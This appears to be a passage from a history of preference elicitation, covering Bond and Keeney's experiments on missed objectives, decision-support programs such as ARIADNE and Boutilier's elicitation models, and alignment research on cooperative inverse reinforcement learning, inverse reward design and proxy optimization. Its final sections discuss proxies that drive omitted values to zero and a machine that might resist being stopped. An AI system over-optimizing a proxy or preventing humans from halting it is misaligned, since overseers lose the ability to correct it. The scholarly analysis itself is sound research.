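Difficulties in a multi-attribute interview can also be a sign that an objective is missing. If how much the hospital chair would give up for a shorter journey depends on how noisy the wards are, Keeney's reasoning implies that the analyst should suspect the chair has left out an objective or is treating a means as an end. She may want both short journeys and quiet wards because they help patients recover.

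Asking why an objective matters does not guarantee a complete list of objectives. The chain from speed to crashes to deaths leaves out people's need to travel, so the road authority could eliminate road deaths by closing every road. AI researchers later proved a theorem about the harm that can result when an objective omits attributes people care about.

### Half the list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how many objectives people leave out. In the first of three experiments in *Generating Objectives*, they asked business students to list every objective that mattered in choosing a business school. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of 28 possible objectives, and marked which of these matched something they had written. The students did the matching themselves, so a general objective on a student's own list could match several items on the master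 list.

In the second experiment, the researchers put the same decision to executives studying part-time, with a slightly longer list. The third involved students who were still choosing a summer internship. The researchers gave them a week to think about it, told them to return to the question several times and sent them a reminder.

| Average number of objectives per person | School, 62 students | School, 70 executives | Internship, 28 students |
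|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Matched to the person's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognized only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In each experiment, people had failed to list slightly more than half of the objectives they ticked, including many that were important to them. In the first, 71 percent of the students had missed at least one of their own top five. The executives ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves, and 35 percent had missed the one they ranked first. On a scale from 1 to 9, the internship students gave an average rating of 7.4 to the objectives they had listed and 6.8 to those they had only recognized.

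Bond and colleagues compared these results with a real case from the 1990s. Keeney had interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, a company formed from about a dozen acquired firms, for about an hour each. He asked what they wanted for the company's customers, shareholders and employees, and for themselves, and let them correct his notes. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, but each executive had mentioned only 14 on average. The group agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because an executive can agree that an objective is the company's without having held it personally.

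Bond and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that people who miss objectives make worse decisions. A student may choose the same internship whether they consider seven objectives or fifteen, especially if one offer is better than the others in most respects.

### Prompts and challenges

To find out why people miss so many of their own objectives, Bond and colleagues asked 94 students to list their objectives in choosing a poster, showed them a longer list and asked them to explain the difference. About half of those who gave usable answers said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. In the earlier experiments, people tended to list several objectives of one kind and almost none of another, which fits the first explanation.

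The researchers then tested whether suggesting categories helped people think of more objectives. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. When prompted to consider personal and professional objectives for the periods before and after graduation, they added an average of 4.5 more and rated these nearly as important as the originals. Some of the additions may have come from having a second chance to think rather than from the categories.

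A further experiment with 158 business students separated the two effects by giving some students categories from the start. These students listed more objectives than students without help (12.7 compared with 9.2), but later recognized just as many that they had missed. Students who saw four sample objectives missed more than either group, perhaps because the samples kept their attention on similar ideas.

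Directly challenging people's lists worked better. In the internship experiment that cast doubt on Phillips's stopping rule, students who were told that most lists are incomplete added an average of 2.8 objectives. When the researchers also asked for at least three, six or nine more, the averages were 3.1, 3.9 and 4.9 respectively. Students who received categories along with the warning added an average of 3.6, which was not reliably more than with the warning alone. The students rated the added objectives as highly as their original ones, so they were apparently not just padding their lists.

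Humphreys and Wisudha also describe interviews with 40 people who lived near a hazardous waste incinerator. The results suggest that a prompt can supply too much as well as too little. People said little when the interviewer only asked for their views, and also when the interviewer gave them a complete set of options, criteria and scores. They covered more issues when asked about several named aspects of the problem, and went into more depth when asked to think of options and criteria themselves.

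People overlook alternatives as well as objectives. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, studied personal decisions for which the good alternatives were not all obvious. People identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they found. In four further studies, people created more and better alternatives when they used their objectives as prompts.

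### Recognizing an objective or acquiring one

Bond and colleagues say that people had the missing objectives but failed to bring them to mind. A critic could reply that people got the objectives from reading the master list. A student who had never thought about meeting people might read "allows me to meet interesting people," decide on the spot that it sounds good, and tick it.

The researchers did check that people were not approving everything. They had the internship students rate an objective that nobody had mentioned, about mentoring other employees, and it averaged only 2.9. Another, about communication skills, which only five students had ticked, averaged 4.7, still well below the 6.8 for recognized objectives. The students were therefore judging what they read, but people can be just as discerning about an idea that is new to them. They gave the ratings about five days after ticking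 the list, so a preference formed while reading the list would have had time to settle.

Students could also tick an objective, such as meeting interesting people, without saying how much pay they would give up for it, and some might have given up none. The master list also mixed means with ends. "Enhances my resume", "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers" and "could lead to a full-time offer from that firm" may all serve the single aim of getting a good job. A student who wrote down that aim and matched it to only one of the three would seem to have missed two objectives. However, the researchers found that students matched generously. One counted a multicultural group of coworkers as the same as meeting senior managers.

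The internship list included both experiencing a new area and being in a specific place, for example near family or friends. A later experiment could show half of a large group only the first of these and the other half only the second. If nearly everyone ticked the one they saw, the list would probably be creating some of the objectives. Researchers could also check past choices. A student who ticks "geographic location" and had applied only to schools near home probably cared about location before seeing the list.

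Bond and colleagues write that people either recall objectives they already have or construct them from more general knowledge. The student may always have enjoyed good company without connecting it with internships. On Fischhoff's intermediate view of preferences, making that connection would be partly discovery and partly construction.

An analyst helping the student choose may not need to know whether she had forgotten to mention good company or only began to want it when she read the list, provided that she still endorses the objective after considering what she would have to give up for it. The difference matters more to someone trying to learn her objectives from her past behavior. Her earlier choices might reveal that she wanted good company if she had merely forgotten to mention it, but not if the objective was new. In the second case, the person who wrote the list also helped to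 decide what she wants.

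## Machines that plan for a user whose utility is unknown, 1984 to 2015

From the 1980s, systems engineers and then AI researchers wrote programs that treat the user's utility function as unknown and choose well enough without learning it exactly. An analyst can spend an hour asking one student what she wants from an internship, but a program that advises thousands of people has to work with a few answers from each.

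### Ranges in place of weights

Andrew Sage and Chelsea White of the University of Virginia built an early program of this kind, ARIADNE, for the US Office of Naval Research. It accepts a range where a decision analyst would normally want a number, as they explain in *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support* (1984). A user can say that a weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4, or only that one attribute matters more than another. Sage and White wanted to avoid pressing people for numbers to the point where it became "overly stressful". *Preference Programming* adds that people who have to state their preferences more precisely than they feel them may distrust the results.

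ARIADNE compares two options by using linear programming to find the permitted weights least favorable to one of them. If that option still scores at least as well as the other, it ranks higher whatever the true weights are. Suppose the hospital chair says that a minute of journey time is worth between $8 million and $15 million. The ring road scores highest throughout that range, so she doesn't need to specify anything more. If her range were $8 million to $25 million, the program could rule out the valley but not rank the other two sites.

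ARIADNE can also work backward from choices to weights. If the chair says she prefers the ring road to both other sites, the program infers that a minute is worth between $5 million and $20 million to her. This is small-scale inverse optimal control, except that the answer is a range.

People sometimes contradict themselves. The chair might say that a minute is worth at most $15 million but also that she prefers the town center to the ring road, a preference that makes sense only if a minute is worth more than $20 million. *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty* (White, Sage and Dozono, 1984) gives procedures for identifying such inconsistencies.

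Ranges, like sensitivity analysis, cannot show how much another answer would be worth. Wang and Boutilier later pointed out in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* that researchers in this tradition had also paid little attention to which question to ask next.

### A few questions for each patient

In 2000, Chajewska and colleagues focused on choosing which questions to ask the user. Their program helps a pregnant woman decide about prenatal testing. She can have one of two tests or neither, and then use any result to decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests increase the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling increases it more, but it is more accurate and doctors can perform it earlier.

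The best choice about prenatal testing depends heavily on how the woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians had often applied one utility function to everybody, and so advised all women over 35 to have a test.

The program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from other women's answers. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility under that distribution and estimates how much the woman would lose on average by following it instead of the one that is truly best for her. If the expected loss is below a set threshold, the program recommends the strategy. Otherwise it asks her the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and repeats.

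An invented case shows how the program chooses a question. Surgery offers a patient a 70 percent chance of full recovery, with a utility of 1, and a 30 percent chance of death, with a utility of 0. Medicine will certainly leave her with a limp. The program considers every utility for the limp from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average is 0.5, which is lower than surgery's expected utility of 0.7, so the program would recommend surgery.

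The program can ask whether she would prefer the limp to a gamble with a given chance of full recovery and otherwise death. If it names a 70 percent chance, she will say yes with probability 0.3. The limp then has an average utility of 0.85, so she should take the medicine. If she says no, she should have surgery. Her expected utility with the question is

0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.745,

so the question is worth 0.045. Naming a 50 percent chance, which would halve the range of possible utilities, is worth only 0.025. Naming a 30 percent chance is worth nothing, because even after a yes the limp would average 0.65, and surgery would still look better.

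The best question here uses the percentage at which the two treatments tie. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the best question is always at such a tie when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so the program has only a limited number of questions to compare. A traditional interviewer would keep changing the percentage until the patient was indifferent, but the program can stop after one answer because her exact utility for the limp no longer affects the choice of treatment.

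The prenatal model had five attributes: the type of test, the condition of the fetus, the loss of the pregnancy, whether the woman knew the fetus's condition, and whether she had a successful pregnancy later. These gave 108 possible combinations, more than 70 of them plausible outcomes. The researchers used the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. They estimated the starting distribution from four-fifths of the women, tested the program on the rest, and rotated the groups. On the scale below, 0 is the worst outcome and 1 is the best. The ranges cover mothers of different ages.

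| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Most questions for one woman | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

With the looser threshold, the program usually did well after three or four questions, but at least one woman lost more than a quarter of the difference in utility between the worst and best outcomes. The threshold limits only the expected loss, so an individual can still lose more. The program tended to overestimate the loss, which made it less likely to stop too early.

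The questions were also fairly easy. The probability in the first one was, on average, 0.41 away from the point at which the woman would have been indifferent. But the computer took the answers from the stored utility functions, so the experiment does not show how patients would cope with the interview.

This program is a direct precedent for Russell's proposal. His example of a machine that should not assume a known objective was one that recommends medical treatments, and Chajewska and colleagues had built such a machine 19 years before *Human Compatible*. His narrower charge does not apply to it either, because the program represents its uncertainty about the objective and learns about the patient's preferences as it runs. Ronald Parr, one of its designers, had co-written a 1995 paper with Russell on planning.

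### Planning the whole interview

The prenatal program looks only one question ahead. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, showed that such a program may ask nothing even when a short series of questions would help a great deal.

His example, retold here with food, has six dishes around a circular table. A diner loves two neighboring dishes, valuing them at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05 each. Each of the six neighboring pairs is equally likely to be the one she loves. She can order a surprise from any neighboring pair, with an even chance of getting either dish, or choose a seventh dish that is worth about 0.75 to her for certain.

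If the program learns that she loves dish 6, her other favorite is either dish 5 or dish 1. A surprise from dishes 5 and 6 is then worth

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725,

which is still less than 0.75. No single answer would change the recommendation, so a program that looks one question ahead values every question at zero and recommends the safe dish. But two or three truthful answers are enough to identify her favorite pair and raise her expected utility to 0.95. Each question costs 0.02 in Boutilier's example, so the series is clearly worth asking.

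Boutilier therefore treated the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for planning when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the user's utility function. At each step, the program either asks a question, which carries a penalty, or makes a final recommendation. It chooses by considering all the questions and answers that might follow. The model also allows for wrong answers, which users gave 3 percent of the time in Boutilier's examples.

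The calculation was hard even for small problems. With four outcomes and six possible decisions, the computer needed more than three hours of preparation, after which it could choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. Because it could only approximate the value of future questions, it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Boutilier wrote that researchers had explored the trade-off between the effort of questioning and the quality of the decision "very little", and named Chajewska and colleagues' work as the main exception. This supports Russell's view that the subject was understudied, though AI researchers had started work on it.

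### Help without questions

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007), Alan Fern, Sriraam Natarajan and colleagues described an assistant that could help a person without asking them anything. The assistant does not know the person's goal, so it estimates the goal from their actions and chooses its own actions to reduce the total cost of reaching it.

In one of their test games, a player crosses a grid to collect a resource and has to open a door at each step. The assistant can open doors for her. Suppose, with invented figures, that she is equally likely to want wood, which lies to the west, or food or gold, which both lie to the east. She steps in the right direction 90 percent of the time. After she steps east, the probability that she wants wood falls from one-third to

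(1/3 × 0.1) / (1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.9) = 0.05.

The assistant should now open the next door to the east. Her goal could still be either food or gold, but opening that door helps with both. In tests with human players, the assistant substantially reduced the effort they needed.

The assistant infers a person's goal from their behavior, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but the inference is easier because the assistant starts with a short list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. It also acts on its conclusions while the person is still working.

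Fern and Prasad Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, named the general problem a hidden-goal Markov decision process. They proved that finding the best policy is computationally very hard in general, even when every action has a predictable effect. They also showed that if the person accepts helpful actions and can easily ignore unhelpful ones, an assistant that does what is most likely to help makes few mistakes. With eight equally likely goals, for example, it makes at most three on average.

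### Choosing for the worst case

All these Bayesian programs need probabilities for the possible utility functions or goals. Other methods need only a set of possibilities and protect the user against the worst of them.

Operations researchers had developed methods for planning when facts are uncertain. In 1973 Allen Soyster showed how to find the best plan that satisfies its constraints whatever values certain coefficients take within given sets. If a product takes between 2 and 3 hours to make and a factory has 60 hours, the plan can include at most 20 units. Using the average of 2.5 hours would allow 24, but the factory would run out of time if each unit took 3 hours. This approach, called robust optimization, can be very cautious when many quantities are uncertain, because it prepares for all of them to go wrong together. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn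 Sim let planners limit how many of these quantities a plan must guard against at once.

The same mathematics can handle an uncertain objective. The analyst adds a variable *t*, requires the plan to score at least *t* under every possible objective, and makes *t* as large as possible.

Wang and Boutilier used a different worst-case rule, minimax regret, in 2003. The regret of an option *a* under a utility function *u* is the amount by which it falls short of the best available option:

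regret(*a*, *u*) = max_b EU(*b*, *u*) − EU(*a*, *u*).

The program finds each option's largest regret under any utility function that fits the user's answers, then recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest. Decision theorists had long used this rule to handle uncertainty about the world, but Wang and Boutilier found no sign that decision analysts had applied it to imprecisely known utilities.

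Suppose the hospital planners know only that a minute is worth between $4 million and $24 million to the chair.

| Site | Regret at $4 million a minute ($ million) | Regret at $24 million a minute ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Town center | 68 | 0 |
| Ring road | 4 | 16 |
| Valley | 0 | 92 |

For each site, regret is largest at one end of the range. The board can therefore choose the ring road now and lose at most $16 million. If that is too much, the analyst can ask whether a minute is worth more than $20 million. If the chair says yes, the town center is best, with zero regret. If she says no, the ring road can lose at most $4 million.

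Wang and Boutilier tested a rule that also chose questions by the worst case, asking the one whose less helpful answer would reduce regret most. It did badly on a simulated bidder with 27 possible combinations of bids for three goods. After at most five questions, every available question had an answer that would not lower the guaranteed limit on the loss, so the program stopped. It could then guarantee only that the loss was no more than about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual loss averaged 0.3.

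They got much better results by estimating how likely each answer was and choosing the question with the largest expected improvement. Across 40 simulated bidders, the average guaranteed maximum loss fell below 0.1 within 20 questions. The actual loss was below 0.1 after only five, so the guarantee was quite pessimistic. The program used probabilities only to choose questions, not to make the recommendation, so a poor estimate could lengthen the interview but not invalidate the guarantee.

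Boutilier and other colleagues later applied minimax regret to products with many features. In their 2006 strategy, the program compares its current recommendation with the alternative that could cause the most regret, then asks the user about a part of the utility function that affects the difference. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) tested a version of this strategy on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible combinations.

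Braziunas and Boutilier grouped the attributes into 13 overlapping sets and scored each set as a whole. This allows for a buyer who prefers red only when the car has two doors. Most questions concerned a few attributes at a time, which people find easier than comparing complete cars. With simulated users, the maximum regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. To reduce it to zero, the program also had to ask about complete cars. They left tests with real people for later.

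Sequences of decisions are harder because the number of possible strategies grows extremely fast. Benabbou and Perny later addressed this in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* with a program that questions the user as it works back through a decision tree. If the user will tolerate a total loss of 0.1 and no path contains more than five decisions, the program asks questions at each decision until the maximum regret there is no more than 0.02. It can then keep only one strategy from that point onward, which keeps the calculation manageable.

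### When the units decide

The Bayesian and worst-case rules can give different recommendations from the same information. Suppose a user has one of two utility functions, *u*₁ or *u*₂, and the program must choose between three options.

| Option | Utility under *u*₁ | Utility under *u*₂ | Largest regret | Average with 90% belief in *u*₁ | Same average after multiplying *u*₂ by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
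| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 17.4 |

Minimax regret selects C, which is never more than 4 points short of the best option. A program that assigns *u*₁ a probability of 90 percent and maximizes expected utility selects A. It is reasonable for the two methods to differ, because minimax regret ignores the evidence for *u*₁, while maximizing expected utility carries a 10 percent risk of giving the user her worst option.

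The last column shows the problem of scale that also affects Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility. Multiplying *u*₂ by 20 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but B now has the higher average.

Boutilier (2003) called this kind of average "expected expected utility", because it averages each option's expected utility over the possible utility functions. He warned that decisions based on it depend on how one represents each utility function, and looked for conditions under which such decisions make sense. A year earlier, he had raised the issue in a footnote, suggesting that a "disquieted reader" could think of the utilities as amounts of money.

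Minimax regret has the same problem. After the multiplication, the largest regrets are 200 for A, 10 for B and 80 for C, so the choice under this rule also switches to B. The rule doesn't require probabilities, but it still requires comparing the size of a loss under one utility function with the size of a loss under another.

The missing information is how much is at stake if each function is correct. The table sets the best option to 10 and the worst to 0 under both functions, but this does not provide that information. A is best under *u*₁ and worst under *u*₂, so the two scales have different endpoints.

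Outcomes that rank the same under both functions can provide a common scale. Suppose the options are treatments, and both functions rank a complete cure best and death worst. Standard gambles might show that the gap between A and B is 1 percent of the gap between cure and death under *u*₁, and 20 percent under *u*₂. A's expected advantage is then 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and B's is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.020. The factor of 20 is correct on this scale, and the program should choose B.

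This relies on Boutilier's condition, which Houlding criticized, that the best outcome has the same value under both functions, as does the worst. That may be a sensible assumption for a single patient whose views about side effects are unknown.

Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (2015) considers all utility functions that fit certain known choices and have a general property, such as risk aversion. Its methods are examples of preference-robust optimization, which looks for the best option under the least favorable utility function in such a set. One method uses certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed sum that a person finds exactly as good, so it is in dollars and does not depend on the scale of the utility function.

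Comparing options by utility or by certainty equivalent can lead to opposite choices. Suppose an investor can have $50 for certain or a 60 percent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The analyst knows only that she prefers more money to less and does not seek risk. If her utility is set at 0 for nothing and 1 for $100, the gamble's expected utility is always 0.6, while the utility of $50 could be as low as 0.5. Maximizing the lowest possible utility therefore means choosing the gamble. But if she is extremely cautious, the gamble may be worth less to her than a guaranteed dollar, so maximizing the lowest possible certainty equivalent means choosing the $50. Minimax regret also leads to the $50.

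### Honest answers and a closed list

The programs that chose their own questions were built to handle few of the ways an interview could go wrong. Wang and Boutilier assumed that every answer was correct. If the surgery patient carelessly says that she prefers the limp to a 70 percent chance of recovery, a program built on that assumption permanently rules out every utility below 0.7 for the limp, which may include her real one. With Boutilier's 3 percent error rate, the same answer leaves a probability of about 7 percent that her utility is below 0.7, so later answers can correct the mistake.

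That error rate is the same for easy and difficult questions, although Chajewska and colleagues point out that people make most mistakes near the point of indifference. They also cite research showing that the order in which an interviewer varies the probabilities affects the final answer, a bias that a fixed rate of random errors does not account for.

Users may also have reasons to mislead the program. Boutilier noted that a seller could use the same methods to predict what customers would buy and increase its own profit. A customer might then want to hide her preferences, much as a car buyer might hide her enthusiasm from the dealer. He suggested modeling this as a game but did not do so. In his main model, the program's only purpose is to serve the user, so she has no reason to lie.

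The list of outcomes was fixed as well. A woman using the prenatal program might care most about how her decision would affect her other children, but none of the five attributes covers this. The program cannot ask about it, so it may estimate her expected loss as close to zero while giving advice that is badly wrong for her. Bond and colleagues found that people initially list fewer than half of their objectives, which suggests that such omissions are common. ARIADNE was more flexible because Sage and White encouraged users to add options and attributes at any stage. The later programs chose their questions more efficiently but gave users less chance to say that the questions were about the wrong things.

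In Boutilier's model, the program also cannot influence the user or the questioning, except by choosing the next question and deciding when to stop. A question never changes the user's utility function, and the interview ends when the program makes its recommendation. The program has no action that could make the user easier to satisfy, discourage her from answering or prevent her from rejecting its advice. The model therefore cannot show whether a machine with such actions would use them.

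Chajewska and colleagues suggested that a program could represent the probability that a user's preferences would change over time. They called this application "more philosophically controversial" and left it for future work. Using it would raise Russell's question of whether to serve a person's present or future preferences, and asking the user more about her current preferences would not answer it.

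## What AI alignment research took over and what it added, 2014 to 2026

Boutilier's program could only ask questions and make a recommendation. In an assistance game, the person and the machine act in the same world, so the machine can learn from what the person does and can help before it has finished learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) gave this model its best-known form.

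### A person who teaches

The game has two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. She knows θ, while the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. At each step both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. If the robot sees that the human wants coffee in the morning, it aims for her to have coffee, rather than coming to want coffee itself.

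Inverse reinforcement learning had assumed that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved by example that this can be a mistake for the person. In their example, the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She makes two items, and the robot sees them and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

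Suppose θ is 0.49. A staple is worth slightly more to her, so an expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was choosing this way would conclude that θ is below 0.5, assume an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. One of each is her best choice when 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), so when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

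The researchers also simulated a robot learning to cross a grid. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while one trying to teach visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved somewhat larger games, including a cooking task. In that task, the human sometimes waits purely as a signal to the robot, because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead it about the recipe.

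Fern and colleagues' model of assistance with hidden goals had treated the person as part of the environment. The main addition in 2016 was to make her a player, which gives her a reason to teach the robot. This also adds an assumption, because the best pair of strategies requires the human and the robot to agree beforehand on what each signal will mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called programming both players in this way "clearly infeasible in reality".

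### The written reward as evidence

Control engineers tuned their cost weights by trial and error, but the finished regulator contained no record of the trials. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed giving the machine such a record. The robot in the paper treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what she wants, and takes into account the situations in which she tested it.

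The key assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behavior in the situations she foresaw:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true value of the resulting behavior in those situations),

where β describes how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Two true rewards that would favor the same behavior in the foreseen situations remain about equally plausible, even if they disagree completely about other situations.

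In an invented example, a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass, and subtracts 1 point for each patch of dirt it crosses. The real terrain also contains lava, which she forgot to penalize. A short route crosses four patches of dirt and one of lava, and a long route crosses ten patches of dirt. A robot that takes the formula literally chooses the short route and loses 4 points. A robot using inverse reward design takes into account that the tests contained no lava, so it doesn't treat the missing penalty as evidence that lava is safe. Suppose it considers a penalty of 100 points, no penalty and a gain of 100 points equally likely. These average to zero, so a robot planning for the average would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst plausible reward, which leads it to take the long route.

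In their simulations, such robots entered lava much less often than literal ones. This held even when the designer had no category for lava and the robot had only raw sensor readings, though the task was harder when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the familiar types. The drawback is that the robot will also avoid unfamiliar terrain that turns out to be valuable, such as a pot of gold. Worst-case planning also brought back the problem of scale that had troubled Boutilier, because rewards have no natural zero and changing the zero can change the robot's choice.

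Inverse reward design resembles Kalman's inverse problem, but it starts from the written reward instead of a control law. It treats that reward as evidence of the designer's judgment and takes account of the environment she wrote it for. It still assumes that she had a settled aim. The follow-up paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the true reward as something the designer "knows implicitly".

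### What happens to an omitted attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omissions that do harm even in familiar conditions, unlike the designer's omission in the lava example, which mattered only in unfamiliar terrain. In the paper's model, the human cares about *L* attributes of the world, more of each is better, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. The robot optimizes a proxy, a formula that contains only some of the attributes.

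Their first theorem is a precise version of Russell's point about omitted variables. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and improve its score.

They illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. In the table, the starting values are invented and no attribute can fall below zero.

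| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but true utility rises and then falls below its starting level.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. It requires that changing the world far enough in any one direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any chosen level. The corresponding mathematical property is called compactness. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level.

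In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects to that condition on two grounds. The first is that omitted attributes may not be able to fall very far. If all four attributes in the table had started at 2, true utility would have risen from 8 to 14.1. The second is that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces the condition with one he calls Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and that every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. A county that already has a hospital with beds meets this condition if any hospital without beds, however cheap and close, would be worse than the one it has. Fully optimizing the proxy must then leave the county worse off than it is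 now.

### How hard the machine optimizes

Parts of this are much older. Hitch and McKean warned in the 1950s that optimizing by a poor criterion could be worse than not optimizing at all. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described organizations that reward one thing while hoping for another, and the economist Charles Goodhart gave his name to the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Doyle came closer to the idea of optimization strength in 1978 by showing that raising the weight on error could make an optimal controller more fragile.

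Hitch and McKean compared criteria, and their remedy was to find a better one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hold the criterion fixed and ask what happens as it is optimized further. They find that optimizing the same criterion can first help and then harm. Of the ideas alignment research added, this one has the strongest claim to be new. It also explains why fields with weaker optimizers could tolerate crude objectives.

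Their remedies are more familiar. One is to keep every omitted attribute at its present level. Another is to let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals with one that lists the attributes that matter most at that moment. Regular replacement guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly for people to react. Wiener had also set this second condition in 1960. Neth replies that anyone who could measure all the attributes well enough to choose the right ones at each step would hardly need a proxy.

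Listing every attribute people care about does not remove the danger. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider machines that value all of these attributes but trade them off differently than people do. A restaurant's AI agent might value both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, yet serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. They prove that, when the possible outcomes are bounded, each Pareto efficient outcome, including the one people like least, can result from some proxy objective of this kind.

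This extends Kuhn and Tucker's 1951 result about weights. No weight makes the canal site score best, but a more general formula that rewards short journeys and low costs can. The theorem is also somewhat reassuring, because such a proxy always leads to an efficient outcome. If the chair values a minute at $10 million, the worst efficient site is the town center, which scores only $40 million worse than the ring road. But a formula that omits beds could leave her with no hospital. Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

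Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer must supply to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable machine. They call performance catastrophic if its average value is below a threshold *v*, which is no higher than a machine could achieve without knowing anything about the world or the designer's wishes. Let *q* be the average value from optimizing an unrelated objective, plus half a standard deviation, and let *a* be the highest average chance of bringing about any one particular outcome. The objective must then contain at least

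(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))]

bits of information about what the designer wants.

If *v* is 0.5, *q* is 0.001 and *a* is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues suppose that a coding agent would need far more. Specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would have to list millions or billions of them because most would turn out to be unattainable. The proof also treats the values of different outcomes as unrelated, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People's values are more regular than that, so the theorems explain why a safe objective could require so much information but don't establish that the amount is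 unattainable.

The same paper gives a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law". Under a mild condition, even a little information about what the designer wants is enough to build an objective that improves on an uninformed policy, as long as something limits how hard the machine optimizes it. The limit is hard to choose. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot locate in advance the point at which further optimization turns harmful. Developers can still stop the optimization when results get worse, as Neth suggests, but only if they notice in time and the machine does not prevent it.

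### From office supplies to houses

For years researchers could solve assistance games only with about ten or twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person wants to build a particular house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant cannot see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

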